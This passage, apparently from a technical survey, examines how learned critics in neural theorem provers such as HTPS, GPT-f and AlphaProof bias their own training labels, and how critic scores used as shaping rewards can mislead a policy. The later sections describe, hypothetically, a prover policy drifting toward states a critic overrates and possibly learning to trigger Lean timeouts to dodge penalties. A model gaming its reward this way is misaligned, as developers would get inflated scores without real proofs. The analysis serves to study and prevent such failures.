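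That explains why hard labels are worse than soft ones, but not why they might be worse than having no critic. One possible reason is the default value of 0.5 for untried tactics. Suppose a critic trained on hard labels gives most open goals a score of about 0.05. After one visit, a tactic that leaves one such goal has a Q of 0.05, while every untried tactic for the original goal still has 0.5. The search would then tend to try the alternatives before going any deeper. Without a critic, the open goal is worth 0.5, so the first tactic stays level with the others and the search can use the policy's probabilities to choose between them.

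Spreading out like this would be especially harmful in Equations, where some proofs run to more than a hundred steps. The explanation fits how the search works, but Lample and colleagues did not test it, and the gap of only four identities may be due to chance.

On Metamath, hard labels did as well as soft ones on test theorems and one point worse on validation theorems. This may be partly because the Metamath prover could already solve 61.0% of validation theorems in eight attempts before online training, while the Equations prover never solved more than 36% of the identities. When most searches fail, more of the goals that could lead to a proof get a label of 0.

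### From synthetic theorems to textbook identities

Equations also tests what happens when the policy moves to unfamiliar goals. The environment has no library of human proofs, so Lample and colleagues generated random theorems by applying its rules to random expressions. The fine-tuned model soon solved them all. The researchers then ran online training on 160 identities of the kind found in mathematics books, without supplying proofs.

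These identities are much harder than the synthetic theorems, partly because the prover has only elementary rules. It has a rule that expands sin(A + B), for example, but it must derive cos²x + sin²x = 1. Even showing that (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps in one worked proof.

The main run solved 91.3% of the identities at least once. The supervised model, which had trained only on synthetic theorems, never exceeded 36% after a similar number of attempts. One of the new proofs showed in 117 steps that tan(3x)(1 − 3 tan²x) = 3 tan x − tan³x. The main run used twice as many machines as the critic comparison, which probably explains much of its lead over the 78.1% reached in that comparison.

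Lample and colleagues conclude that online training can adapt both the policy and the critic to a completely new domain. The evidence is strong for the system as a whole but weaker for the critic, because they did not measure how accurately it scored goals from the identities. The version without a critic also reached 65.6%, about 30 points above the supervised model's best, so much of the improvement came from retraining the policy on its own proofs.

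The 91.3% was also measured on statements the prover had practised on. That is a fair measure if the aim is to prove a fixed list of theorems, but it doesn't show how well the prover would do on new ones. The same applies to the best-known Metamath result, in which the prover solved 82.6% of the validation theorems at least once. Those theorems were part of the online training, as noted in the chat exchange between Rute and Polu. On test theorems that the prover had not practised on, online training raised pass@8 from 55.8% to 65.6% and pass@32 from 61.2% to 72.4%.

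The improvement on Lean was smaller. On the miniF2F test problems, pass@64 rose from 35.3% for the supervised model to 38.9% after one day of online training and 40.6% after seven. A separate run that used miniF2F's validation problems for training reached 41.0%. GPT-f's Lean version had scored 36.6% after about 2,000 GPU-days of training, while the one-day run took 230.

Later provers have scored far higher. *REAL-Prover* (2025) lists the 41.0% beside 67.6% for STP, which writes whole proofs and made 25,600 attempts at each problem. The two systems used different budgets and models, so their scores are a poor comparison of methods. Tree search has also kept improving, and *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a tree-search prover that has saturated miniF2F.

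### What the refresh test can show

In Equations, the prover did better the more often the copies running its searches loaded new weights. On Metamath, Lample and colleagues compared online training only with a model whose weights were never updated. That model levelled off at 66% of validation theorems, while the online prover had proved more than 74% after seven days. Both had made the same number of attempts, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

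Neither test isolates the effect of a stale critic, because the policy and critic share one network and every refresh replaces both. The comparison with no updates is even harder to interpret, because it uses the supervised model, whose critic was untrained rather than stale.

A cleaner test would store two sets of weights on each searching copy, one for the policy, refreshed every five minutes, and one for the critic, refreshed every six hours. A second run could swap the two intervals, and a third could refresh both sets every five minutes. The test is possible with shared weights, but it would take more computation because the network would have to process each goal twice. If the first run found nearly as many proofs as the third, most of the benefit of frequent refreshes would have to come from the policy.

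### ABEL and smaller training sets

*ABEL* (Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues, 2024), a successor to HTPS, kept online training and tree search but reduced the training set to a few hundred examples. The main Lean run of HTPS had drawn half its statements from a library of about 24,000 theorems and half from 327 competition-style problems. Gloeckle and colleagues report performance comparable to the best provers of the time and present ABEL as a baseline that other researchers can easily reproduce.

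HTPS had already shown that a small set of statements can produce a lot of training data. Its Equations run practised on only 160 identities, and its Lean run tried to prove each competition-style problem about 250 times on the first day. Repeating the same theorems risks the overfitting that hurt GPT-f's repeated training. ABEL's results suggest that a prover can do well despite this risk, but an overall score doesn't measure a critic's accuracy.

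Gloeckle released ABEL as open source in March 2026. Lample and colleagues had expected their distributed training code to be hard to release because it depended on Meta's infrastructure. ABEL may make it easier for researchers outside Meta to run experiments such as refreshing the policy and critic at different rates.

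## How a critic shapes the data that retrains it

The critic helps decide which goals a search visits, so a wrong score can affect whether the search gathers the labels that would correct it. If a goal's score is too low, the search may hardly visit that goal. If the score is too high, the search may visit the goal many times and still end without showing whether the goal has a proof.

### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

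Banks have a similar problem, because a lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that makes these decisions and then trains on the results. If the model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, its data will include no repayments from them, so it will keep rejecting them. Wrongly accepting applicants is less of a problem, because their defaults train the model to reject similar ones.

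This situation is generally called selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising it in machine learning and relates it to verification bias in medicine, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for a biased sample often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. Many such corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, which can't help when a kind of case never gets a label.

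*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which the labelled cases are enough to recover the quantities it studies. First, among cases with the same recorded information, whether a label is missing must not depend on what the label would have been. Second, every kind of case must have at least some minimum chance of getting a label, a condition called strict overlap. The first condition is hard to meet in a courtroom, where a judge may notice things that nobody writes down. It is easier to meet in proof search, because the search is a program and its developers can record everything its choices depended on. Strict overlap is harder for a prover, because a search can leave some kinds of goal almost entirely unexplored.

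Provers also differ from banks in how much they learn from a wrong acceptance. A loan eventually ends in repayment or default, so the bank's model corrects its false acceptances through experience. A critic may not, because a search can work on an unprovable goal until the budget runs out and never get a definite answer.

### Provable goals with low scores

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how long a low score can delay a search. It uses the PUCT rule from HTPS with the exploration constant c set to 1.

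Suppose a goal has two tactics. Tactic A leaves one provable goal, which the critic scores at 0.05. Tactic B leaves a goal that keeps returning a value of 0.6. Because untried tactics start at 0.5, A's low score can't delay its first visit. But that visit returns 0.05, and from then on A's average is 0.05. After n visits to the parent goal, one of them to A, the two tactics have these PUCT scores:

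- A: 0.05 + P(A) × √n / 2
- B: 0.6 + P(B) × √n / n

If the policy gives both tactics a probability of 0.5, B still scores higher after eight visits to the parent, 0.78 to 0.76. After nine visits A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.77, so the search visits it a second time. If the policy gives A 0.05 and B 0.95, A does not get its second visit until the parent has had 558 visits.

Repeating the calculation with a better score for A, 0.7, shows how the two errors combine. The table gives the number of visits to the parent before A gets its second visit.

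| Policy's probability for A | Critic scores A's goal at 0.7 | Critic scores A's goal at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 558 |

With a good score, a low probability delays the second visit to 31, nearly all of which is the wait for the first visit, while a low score with a fair probability delays it only to 9. When both are low, the delay is far longer than the sum of those two delays, because only the exploration bonus can make up for A's low average, and the bonus is proportional to the policy's probability.

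A second visit to A may not be enough either, because each visit extends that branch by at most one tactic. If the proof of A's goal takes three tactics in a row, the search needs at least three visits to find it. The third visit comes after 17 visits to the parent with equal probabilities and after about 1,200 with unequal ones. By then the search may have run out of budget, or proved the theorem through B and stopped.

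HTPS gives no label to a goal that remains unsolved after only a few visits. The critic's score of 0.05 is therefore not corrected directly, though it may still change as the critic trains on similar goals. GPT-f labels every unproved goal 0, which would have reinforced the low score even though the search had barely explored the goal.

The policy can make the delay worse in the next round. If the proofs it trains on use B, tactics like B become more probable and tactics like A less so. This does no harm on theorems that B can prove, but it makes a later theorem that needs a tactic like A harder to prove.

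The delay before A's second visit also depends on B. If B does not lead to a proof and its average falls to 0.3, the delay is 168 visits instead of 558, even with the unequal probabilities. Low scores therefore cause the longest delays when the search has an alternative whose score is too high and stays too high.

### Unprovable goals with high scores

A false goal's score can stay too high because there may always be another legal step to take from it. In Lample and colleagues' Equations environment, one rule replaces any expression A with A + B − B, where the prover chooses B. The prover can use it to turn the false statement x = x + 1 into x + y − y = x + 1, and can then apply the rule again. If at least one sampled tactic works at every goal along the way, HTPS never marks the original goal invalid and so never labels it 0.

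Provers block some of these endless branches. Kripner and Straka discard any tactic that leads back to a goal higher up on the same path, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in one representative run. HTPS has a similar rule. Such checks catch a prover that swaps the two sides of an equation and then swaps them back, but not one that makes the equation longer every time. It is unclear how often real provers keep lengthening a goal like this. A policy trained on human proofs may seldom propose pointless steps, in which case many false goals will run out of valid tactics and get their 0.

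A well-visited goal that is neither solved nor invalid gets a bootstrapped target instead, and a simple model shows what that can do to a wrong score. Like the calculation for low scores, it is an illustration and describes no actual training run. It assumes that:

- the critic gives the same score, c, to every goal in a family of unprovable goals, and each tactic leads only to more goals in the family;
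- the search proves none of these goals, not even as a side condition;
- the selected tactic leaves two goals in a share p of cases, the search finds the goal invalid in a share q, and in the rest the tactic leaves one goal;
- the label is the average value one tactic further down, with no reduction for depth, and the critic learns it exactly.

A tactic that leaves one goal returns c. A tactic that leaves two returns c × c, because HTPS multiplies their values, and an invalid goal returns 0. One round of searching and retraining therefore changes the score from c to:

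(1 − p − q)c + pc²

The next table starts from a score of 0.5.

| Share that split (p) | Share found invalid (q) | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.450 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.358 | 0.07 |

When no goals split and none prove invalid, each label is the critic's own score, and retraining preserves any score, even a wrong one. The critic would fit these labels perfectly, so its training loss would not reveal the errors.

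Splitting lowers the score only because two doubtful goals are worth less than one. This effect almost disappears when the score is close to 1. With p at 0.1 and q at 0, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.945 in the first round and takes about 30 rounds to reach 0.5. Splitting never lowers a score of exactly 1, since 1 × 1 is 1. Invalid goals have a more reliable effect because they lower the label whatever the critic's score is.

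These assumptions can make the correction look slower or faster than it is. A real search often looks several tactics ahead, which speeds up the correction. Under the same assumptions, a label based on goals ten tactics down equals the result of ten rounds, so with p at 0.1 a score of 0.5 would fall to 0.27 in a single round. But many splits won't lower the label at all. In Equations, for example, replacing √(A²) with A also leaves the goal A > 0. If the search proves that goal, its value is 1 and the product stays at c.

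HTPS also takes its label from the tactic it ranks highest, which tends to push scores up. Suppose two tactics lead to equally hopeless goals, and the critic happens to score one at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. The search will favour the second, so the label will probably be closer to 0.6 than to the average of 0.5. With enough tactics to choose from at each goal, this upward push could cancel the effect of occasional splits.

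HTPS's reduction for depth has the opposite effect. Each search uses a factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, which average 0.91. If values are multiplied by that average each round, a score of 0.5 falls to about 0.20 after ten rounds, even with no splits or invalid goals. But the reduction applies equally to provable goals that the search hasn't solved yet, so it lowers the critic's scores without helping it distinguish provable goals from invalid ones.

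### What an unfinished search shows

When a search runs out of budget, we know only that it found no proof within that budget, so it is a mistake to label the goal 0. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, their survival time is at least the length of the trial, and it would be similarly wrong to record the last day as the date of death.

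HTPS gives each search a random budget of 1,000 to 10,000 expansions, and small budgets are more common than large ones. If finding a certain proof always took 5,000 expansions, about 30% of searches would find it and the rest would leave the theorem unsolved, even with the same policy and critic.

AlphaProof's results suggest that this matters a great deal for hard problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, tested it on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry. It solved 33.2% of them with two minutes of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, and 43.7% with twelve TPU hours per problem. Further training on variants of each problem, at 500 TPU days per problem, raised this to 58.3%. So with far more computation, the system solved more than a third of the problems it had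 not solved in two minutes.

The effect is smaller where a prover already does well. Wang and colleagues' trained prover solved 188 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with 512 simulations per search, and 195 with 8,192. Both sets of figures are for whole theorems chosen because they are true. Within a search, bad tactics create many goals that have no proof, so a smaller share of unsolved goals than of unsolved theorems will be provable.

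In a proof search, the critic's scores help determine how much effort each goal gets, so the goals with the lowest scores tend to get the least. A goal that the critic scores too low will therefore look unprovable more often than an equally hard goal with an accurate score. Standard methods for censored data may not correct this bias, because they usually assume that the cut-off is independent of the outcome.

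Li and colleagues' method for repairing failed proofs has this problem in its training data. Their critic learns from pairs of states in which one is marked as the better choice. On a successful path, later states rank above earlier ones. Any failed proof outside every successful path ranks below the root, which stands for writing a new proof from scratch. This second rule is meant to steer the critic away from attempts whose repairs never succeed, but as stated it also covers attempts that the search never tried to repair. If the search skips an attempt because the critic gave it a low score, the next critic learns that the attempt was a bad choice.

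The rule may still be useful on average, because most failed attempts are probably worse starting points than a fresh proof, and a critic needs some negative examples. HTPS leaves little-visited goals unlabelled, which avoids the false negatives but gives the critic no training data on those goals.

### Learning only from successful proofs

Some provers leave unsolved goals out of the training data, so they don't have to decide how to label them. Wang and colleagues train both the policy and the critic only on proofs that pass Lean's final check. Kripner and Straka do the same but also mix in human proofs. Hubert and colleagues describe a similar approach that also uses successful disproofs. The critics in all three systems predict how much work remains, and a finished proof shows exactly how many tactics followed each state.

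This removes two of the problems with HTPS's labels. A search that runs out of budget adds no false zeros, and the critic's own estimates don't enter the label, because the label is a count taken from a finished proof. The recurrence therefore doesn't apply to these critics.

The critic trains only on states that were on the way to a proof, so it learns to predict how many more tactics the proof will take if the state leads to one. A goal can have a short proof that the prover rarely finds. Suppose the prover finds a three-tactic proof of one goal in only 10% of searches, and always finds a six-tactic proof of a second goal. The successful proofs label the first goal 3 and the second 6, so a critic that learned these labels exactly would rank the first goal as the better choice. A critic trained on the share of searches that succeed would score them 0.1 and 1, and so rank the second goal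 higher.

A goal with no proof has no correct number of remaining tactics, but the critic still predicts one, based on the provable goals that look most similar. If a false goal looks like one that usually takes two tactics, the critic will predict about two, and the next round of training won't correct the estimate, however many searches fail on that goal.

The search can correct some of this. In REAP, each tactic adds 1 to the cost of a branch, so a branch that keeps going without reaching a proof gradually looks worse. The correction is slow because REAP's selection rule multiplies a branch's value by 0.99 for each tactic of estimated cost, so ten extra tactics lower it by about 10%. Each new search also starts with the same mistaken estimate, because the failed search added nothing to the critic's training data.

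Success-only labels still depend on which goals the search visited. If a low score or a low policy probability keeps the search from finding a proof, the proof never reaches the training data. Kripner and Straka's method of choosing theorems adds another layer of selection. If their system has not proved a theorem after a set number of attempts, it picks that theorem less often. This saves computation for theorems near the limit of the prover's ability, but the prover may be slow to return to a theorem that it has since become able to prove.

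It isn't clear which kind of data trains a better critic, because the systems differ in too many other ways for their scores to be compared. Kripner and Straka also say they lacked the computing resources to properly test most of their design choices. A direct test would train two critics on the same searches, one on every labelled goal and the other only on the successful proofs, then use each with the same policy.

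### What can break the loop

The kernel provides the most dependable correction to the critic. When it accepts a proof, HTPS labels every goal in that proof 1, whatever the critic's score was. HTPS also stores each distinct goal once per search, so a goal neglected on one route may still be reached and proved by another. A label marking a goal invalid is weaker evidence, since it depends on which tactics the policy happened to sample. A goal gets neither label unless the search reaches it.

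Exploration makes that more likely. In the example with tactics A and B, A gets its second visit after 558 visits when c is 1. Raising c to 10 reduces that to 55, while lowering it to 0.1 increases it to about 48,000, far beyond any HTPS budget. HTPS draws c on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100, so about a quarter of its searches use a value above 10, or about 60 searches for a theorem that the prover attempts 250 times. These searches spend more time on bad branches, but they can also supply labels that searches with a lower c would miss.

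Lample and colleagues also vary the policy's sampling temperature, which controls how often it proposes unlikely tactics, partly because a model may become too confident as it trains. Their random settings helped on Equations and had mixed results on Metamath. This is consistent with varied searches giving the critic better data, but they changed all the settings together and did not measure the critic's errors.

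Wang and colleagues weaken the policy's influence on the selection rule by applying a temperature of 150 to its log-probabilities. If this means dividing them by 150, as it usually does, probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 become 0.495 and 0.505. That would bring A's second visit in the HTPS example back to about the ninth. The policy still has some influence because a tactic gets extra weight each time the policy samples it.

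Their prover also samples more tactics at states it has visited often, a method it takes from AlphaProof. With the published settings, a state gets its second batch of tactics after about 148 visits. This can help prove a goal for which the first batch missed the right tactic. It does little for a goal that the critic scores too low, because the search is unlikely to visit that goal often enough.

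Duplicate tactics can narrow the search too. In a representative run of NanoProof, Kripner and Straka found that duplicates reduced the number of distinct tactics at 32% of the states. They therefore limited how many tactics in a batch could begin with the same token. With only 16 simulations per search, this raised the share of miniF2F validation problems solved by 2.0 percentage points. The result supports a wider choice of tactics, but it does not directly show whether the critic improved.

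Li and colleagues collect their first training data with a random search that gives every failed attempt the same chance of selection, so no earlier critic influences the data their first critic learns from. Later searches favour attempts with higher scores but still give every attempt some chance of selection. They point out that an unlimited search would eventually try everything. With a limited budget, however, a low-scoring attempt may never be selected. If there are only two options and their scores differ by 5, the lower-scoring one has a 0.7% chance of being picked each time and about a 35% chance of being picked at least once in 64 selections.

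The argument for letting the critic guide the later searches is that it leads to useful repairs that a random search would seldom find. This is a real benefit, because a critic that learned only from random searches would see few long, successful repairs, where its guidance could help most.

Pacchiano and colleagues propose a more selective kind of exploration for the bank loan problem. Before rejecting an applicant, their method adds that person to the training data as if they had repaid and retrains the model. If the model now predicts repayment, the bank makes the loan. The invented repayment can change the prediction when the data contain few similar applicants, but it has little effect when many similar applicants have defaulted. In their analysis, the method was 3 to 5 times more likely to overturn a wrong rejection than a correct one.

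A prover could use the same idea to reconsider neglected goals, but it would have less protection against mistaken optimism. The method can be optimistic about loans because each one returns a true label, and enough defaults will outweigh the invented repayments. A false goal may return no label, or one built from the critic's own scores. The prover would need to limit the extra effort it spends on each goal and record which goals have reached that limit.

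### Checking for neglected goals

A loop of this kind can improve a prover for a long time, as it did in AlphaProof's training. Hubert and colleagues report that the share of training problems it could neither prove nor disprove fell steadily, and that later versions needed far fewer simulations to reach a given success rate. The final version solved about 30% of the olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more. This seems unlikely if bad scores were cutting off most of the useful branches. But the policy improved at the same time, and the overall success rate doesn't show which provable goals the searches kept missing.

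Developers usually check a critic on goals that already have labels, which would miss them too because it leaves out the goals that the search neglected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites a medical example in which testing a model only on patients with known outcomes could give a badly biased picture of how well it would work on everyone else.

A random audit would avoid this bias. Developers could randomly sample 1,000 goals that the critic scored below 0.1 and the search hardly visited, then run a fresh search on each with a full budget. If the new searches proved 200 of them, the critic's scores for such goals would be far too low. Developers could also add the proofs to the training data. No prover team appears to have published such an audit.

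The same audit is less conclusive for goals whose scores may be too high. If the prover fails to prove most of a random sample of goals scored above 0.8, the scores are too high for that prover and budget, but the audit can't distinguish goals that have no proof from goals that only need a longer search.

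## When a critic's errors become rewards

A wrong score from the critic can keep a proof out of the training data. It can do more harm if developers also use the critic's scores as rewards, because the policy may be rewarded for a failed proof attempt.

### When the policy learns only from verified proofs

In GPT-f and HTPS, the policy learns to imitate tactics only from proofs that the checker accepted. A critic that overrates an unprovable goal may waste search time, but the policy gets no training examples from the failed search.

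The error can still affect which proofs the policy trains on. Suppose 100 training theorems need induction and another 100 need algebra. With an accurate critic, the prover would prove 60 of each. If the critic underrates the goals that induction creates, the prover might still prove 60 of the algebra theorems but only 15 of the induction theorems. The policy then trains on four algebra proofs for every induction proof, and it will probably propose induction less often in the next round. All 75 proofs are correct, so checking them again wouldn't reveal the problem.

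A critic that chooses among verified proofs can also influence the length and style of the proofs the policy imitates, but every candidate is still a valid proof.

In some systems, the critic's errors can't change the prover. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026), a search plans proofs in ordinary language, and a prover with fixed weights tries to write them in Lean. Each proposed step of a plan receives the critic's score plus the share of the attempted Lean proofs that compile. Both numbers run from 0 to 1, so a step can look promising even if nothing compiles. The total affects only where the search goes next.

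The policy loses this protection if it learns from unfinished proofs. Lample and colleagues trained a policy this way when they had it imitate the search's preferences at every well-visited goal. On Metamath, the prover then solved 51.6% of validation theorems in eight attempts, compared with 61.0% for the supervised model before any online training. As on Equations, the critic may not be the main cause of the drop, since training on every proof of each theorem also lowered the result, to 57.4%.

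### Rewarding a rise in the score

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as it can. The obvious reward for a prover is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if not. A developer can add a shaping reward, a smaller amount for each step that seems to make progress.

Some ways of turning a critic's scores into rewards fail badly. If the policy received the critic's score as a reward at every state it reached, 20 pointless steps among states scored 0.6 would earn 12, far more than the 1 for a proof. Rewarding only rises in the score has a similar flaw, because a policy could move back and forth between states scored 0.4 and 0.6 and earn 0.2 on each round trip.

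Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known "bugs" of this kind to the form of the reward, and they give a form that avoids them. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. If the potential is the critic's score and γ is 1, the shaping reward is the change in the score, so a fall subtracts as much reward as an equal rise adds.

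Adding this reward doesn't change which policy is best, whatever potential the developer chooses. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change, except rescaling the original reward, may make an inferior policy look best unless the developer knows more about the problem.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards for an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with γ = 1:

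[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels (the sum telescopes). An attempt that returns to its starting state therefore has a total of zero, and a wrong score for an intermediate state can't change the total. With discounting, the total after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The cancellation requires a single sequence of states, but proofs branch, so a prover needs one score for all the open goals together at each step. Suppose a tactic replaces a goal that scores 0.5 with two goals that score 0.8 each. If the two are independent, the chance of proving both is 0.64, and the reward for the step should be 0.14. Rewarding the increase on each new goal separately would give 0.6 and encourage the policy to split goals even when splitting doesn't help.

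### The score at the end of an attempt

The first and last potentials don't cancel. Suppose γ is 1 and an attempt starts at a score of 0.2, moves to 0.5, then 0.4, and runs out of budget at 0.9. It earns 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, a total of 0.7, without proving anything. An attempt that fails at 0.1 from the same start earns −0.1, so training will favour the first attempt.

When a critic gives a failed proof attempt a high score, the policy learns to make similar attempts. This may be useful if the first attempt was close to a proof. If the critic is wrong, the policy learns to reach states that the critic overrates. This is a form of drift, a change in the policy that raises the scores the critic gives without yielding more or better proofs.

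Setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt removes the problem. The attempt that reached 0.9 then loses 0.9 when it stops, so its total becomes −0.2, the same as every other failed attempt from that start. The next table includes the kernel's reward of 1 for a proof, and its middle column assumes that a finished proof has a potential of 1.

| Attempt, starting from a score of 0.2 | Total if the last score counts | Total if the final potential is zero |
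|---|---|---|
| Fails at a score of 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Fails at a score of 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Finds a proof | 1.8 | 0.8 |

In the last column, a proof is worth exactly 1 more than a failure, as it would be without shaping.

When rewards are discounted, the potential at the end of every attempt has to be zero. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and every attempt ends with a potential of 1, that potential adds about 0.90 to the return from a 10-step attempt but only 0.61 to the return from a 50-step one, so the policy would gain by failing early. When γ is 1, any final potential works as long as it is the same for every ending.

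When a proof attempt runs out of time, keeping the critic's last score would reward the policy for an unconfirmed guess. A developer might still hesitate to count the timeout as a failure, because the remaining goals may well be provable.

When all failures receive the same total reward, the shaping reward does nothing useful if training credits every tactic in an attempt with the whole total. It can help if training credits each tactic mainly with the rewards that soon follow it, because a good tactic is then rewarded straight away. But the critic's errors can also mislead the policy this way, because a tactic that leads to an overrated state is rewarded at once, while the matching penalty may come many steps later. Until training has taken that penalty into account, the policy may favour the wrong tactic.

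Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, cite an earlier result that helps explain this. For a learner that keeps a table of estimated values, adding a fixed potential has the same effect as using the potentials as its initial estimates. The critic's errors then become errors in those initial estimates, which the learner will correct with enough experience. But this requires trying every action in every state repeatedly, and a prover never visits most states. The guarantee is therefore about which policy is best, not how close a real training run will get to it.

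### A critic that changes during an attempt

The middle terms cancel only if each state has the same score when the policy enters it and when it leaves. In online training, the critic may be replaced between those two steps, which can change the score.

Suppose an attempt starts in a state with a score of 0.2 and enters one with a score of 0.6, which earns a reward of 0.4. The critic then updates and lowers the new state's score to 0.3. The attempt fails there and its final potential is zero, so the last reward is −0.3. The total is 0.1, whereas it would have been −0.2 without the update. The extra 0.3 is the amount by which the update lowered the state's score.

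The policy therefore gains reward when an update lowers the score of the state an attempt is in, and loses reward when an update raises it. If retraining corrects an overrated state, any attempt then in that state keeps part of the mistaken reward. A policy can hardly predict when updates will arrive, so this may amount to little more than noise. It would matter more if most attempts spanned an update and the critic kept lowering its scores for the same kind of state.

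Devlin and Kudenko give a condition that prevents this. The potential may change over time, but each step must use the potentials that the states had when the learner arrived at them:

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival at s, and t′ the time of arrival at s′. In the example, the prover would store the 0.6 and subtract it on leaving, whatever value the new critic gives, and the total would again be −0.2. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the shaped total for any sequence of states equals the unshaped total minus the first state's potential, so the best policy stays the same. They also show that the learner can settle before the potential does, contrary to what some researchers had believed, and they test learners with random potentials that never settle.

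The proof that potential-based reward shaping preserves the optimal policy sums an infinite sequence of discounted rewards, so there is no final score to remove. An attempt to prove a theorem does end, so its final potential must be set to zero for the result to hold.

A simpler solution is to update the critic only between attempts. Each attempt then has one fixed potential, and no extra term appears. When training compares several attempts at the same theorem, they should still all use the same critic. If the old critic scores the theorem at 0.2 and the new one at 0.5, failed attempts receive −0.2 before the update and −0.5 after it, so the earlier attempts look better by 0.3 even though all of them failed.

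### How long a stale critic keeps paying

If the last score does count, a stale critic can turn the policy away from proofs altogether. Suppose the policy can take one of two routes from a start with a score of 0.2:

- The first leads to a state that has no proof but a score of 0.9, so it always earns 0.7.
- The second finds a proof 10% of the time, which earns 1.8, and otherwise fails at a score of 0.3, which earns 0.1. Its average is 0.27.

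Training would favour the first route, though it never produces a proof. The second route would have to succeed about 35% of the time to earn as much. With a final potential of zero, the averages would be −0.2 and −0.1, so training would favour the second route.

A critic that never updates will pay 0.7 for the first route indefinitely. Further training only makes the policy better at collecting it. Retraining the critic removes the incentive once the score of 0.9 falls below 0.47, if nothing else changes. Whether that happens depends on the labels:

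- GPT-f's labels count every unproved goal as 0, so they would push the score down quickly.
- With HTPS's labels, the score falls if searches find some of the goals invalid. In the simple model from the previous section, with no splits and 10% of goals found invalid in each round, it takes seven rounds to fall below 0.47. If no goals prove invalid, the score stays at 0.9.
- Labels that come only from successful proofs never include the state, so its score changes only through what the critic learns about other states.

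A recently updated critic can therefore give the same mistaken reward as an outdated one. The mistaken reward stops only if the new labels contradict the old score. By then the policy may have found another overrated state. Work on reward models for language models has examined whether this process can end in collapse.

These numbers show only what could happen in a prover. None of the provers described so far uses a learned critic's score to reward its policy.

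### Taking step rewards from Lean

A developer can avoid a learned critic's errors by taking step rewards from the proof assistant. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun train models that write a whole proof at once. Lean checks the proof and reports which tactics caused errors. The reward for each tactic is:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof;
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error;
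- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.

The tactics after an error all get the lower reward because the model wrote them as a continuation of something invalid.

For each theorem, the model writes four proofs. Training subtracts their success rate from each tactic's reward and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If one of the four proofs succeeds, its tactics get 0.75, while tactics in the failed proofs get −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from that error onward. A second signal rewards or penalises the proof as a whole and applies to every token.

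A failed proof can't earn a positive reward under this scheme, however plausible it looks, but the timeout rule may create a loophole. If Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check a proof, the attempt counts as a failure but its tactics get 0, which is better than the −0.05 for a sound tactic in a failed proof. A policy could in principle learn to cause timeouts. Average proof length stayed stable during training, which is mildly reassuring, but a short tactic can also be slow.

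Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 theorems, which took less than a day on four GPUs. The table gives the results for one of them, STP-Lean, on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Rewards used in training | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
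| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

Adding the tactic rewards to the whole-proof reward raised the score on miniF2F by 1.3 points, or about three problems out of 244. On ProofNet it raised the score by 1.2 points with 32 attempts and made no difference with 64. The second model, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet with 64 attempts. Most of these results are improvements, but they are small. The margins of error that Kim and Yun report also seem to come from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so results from another training run might differ by more than those margins.

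It is also unclear how much Lean's judgement of individual tactics contributed. When Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same −0.1, the score on miniF2F with 64 attempts fell from 59.2% to 58.7%, but with 32 attempts it rose from 57.1% to 57.7%. ProofNet scores fell by about one point in both cases.

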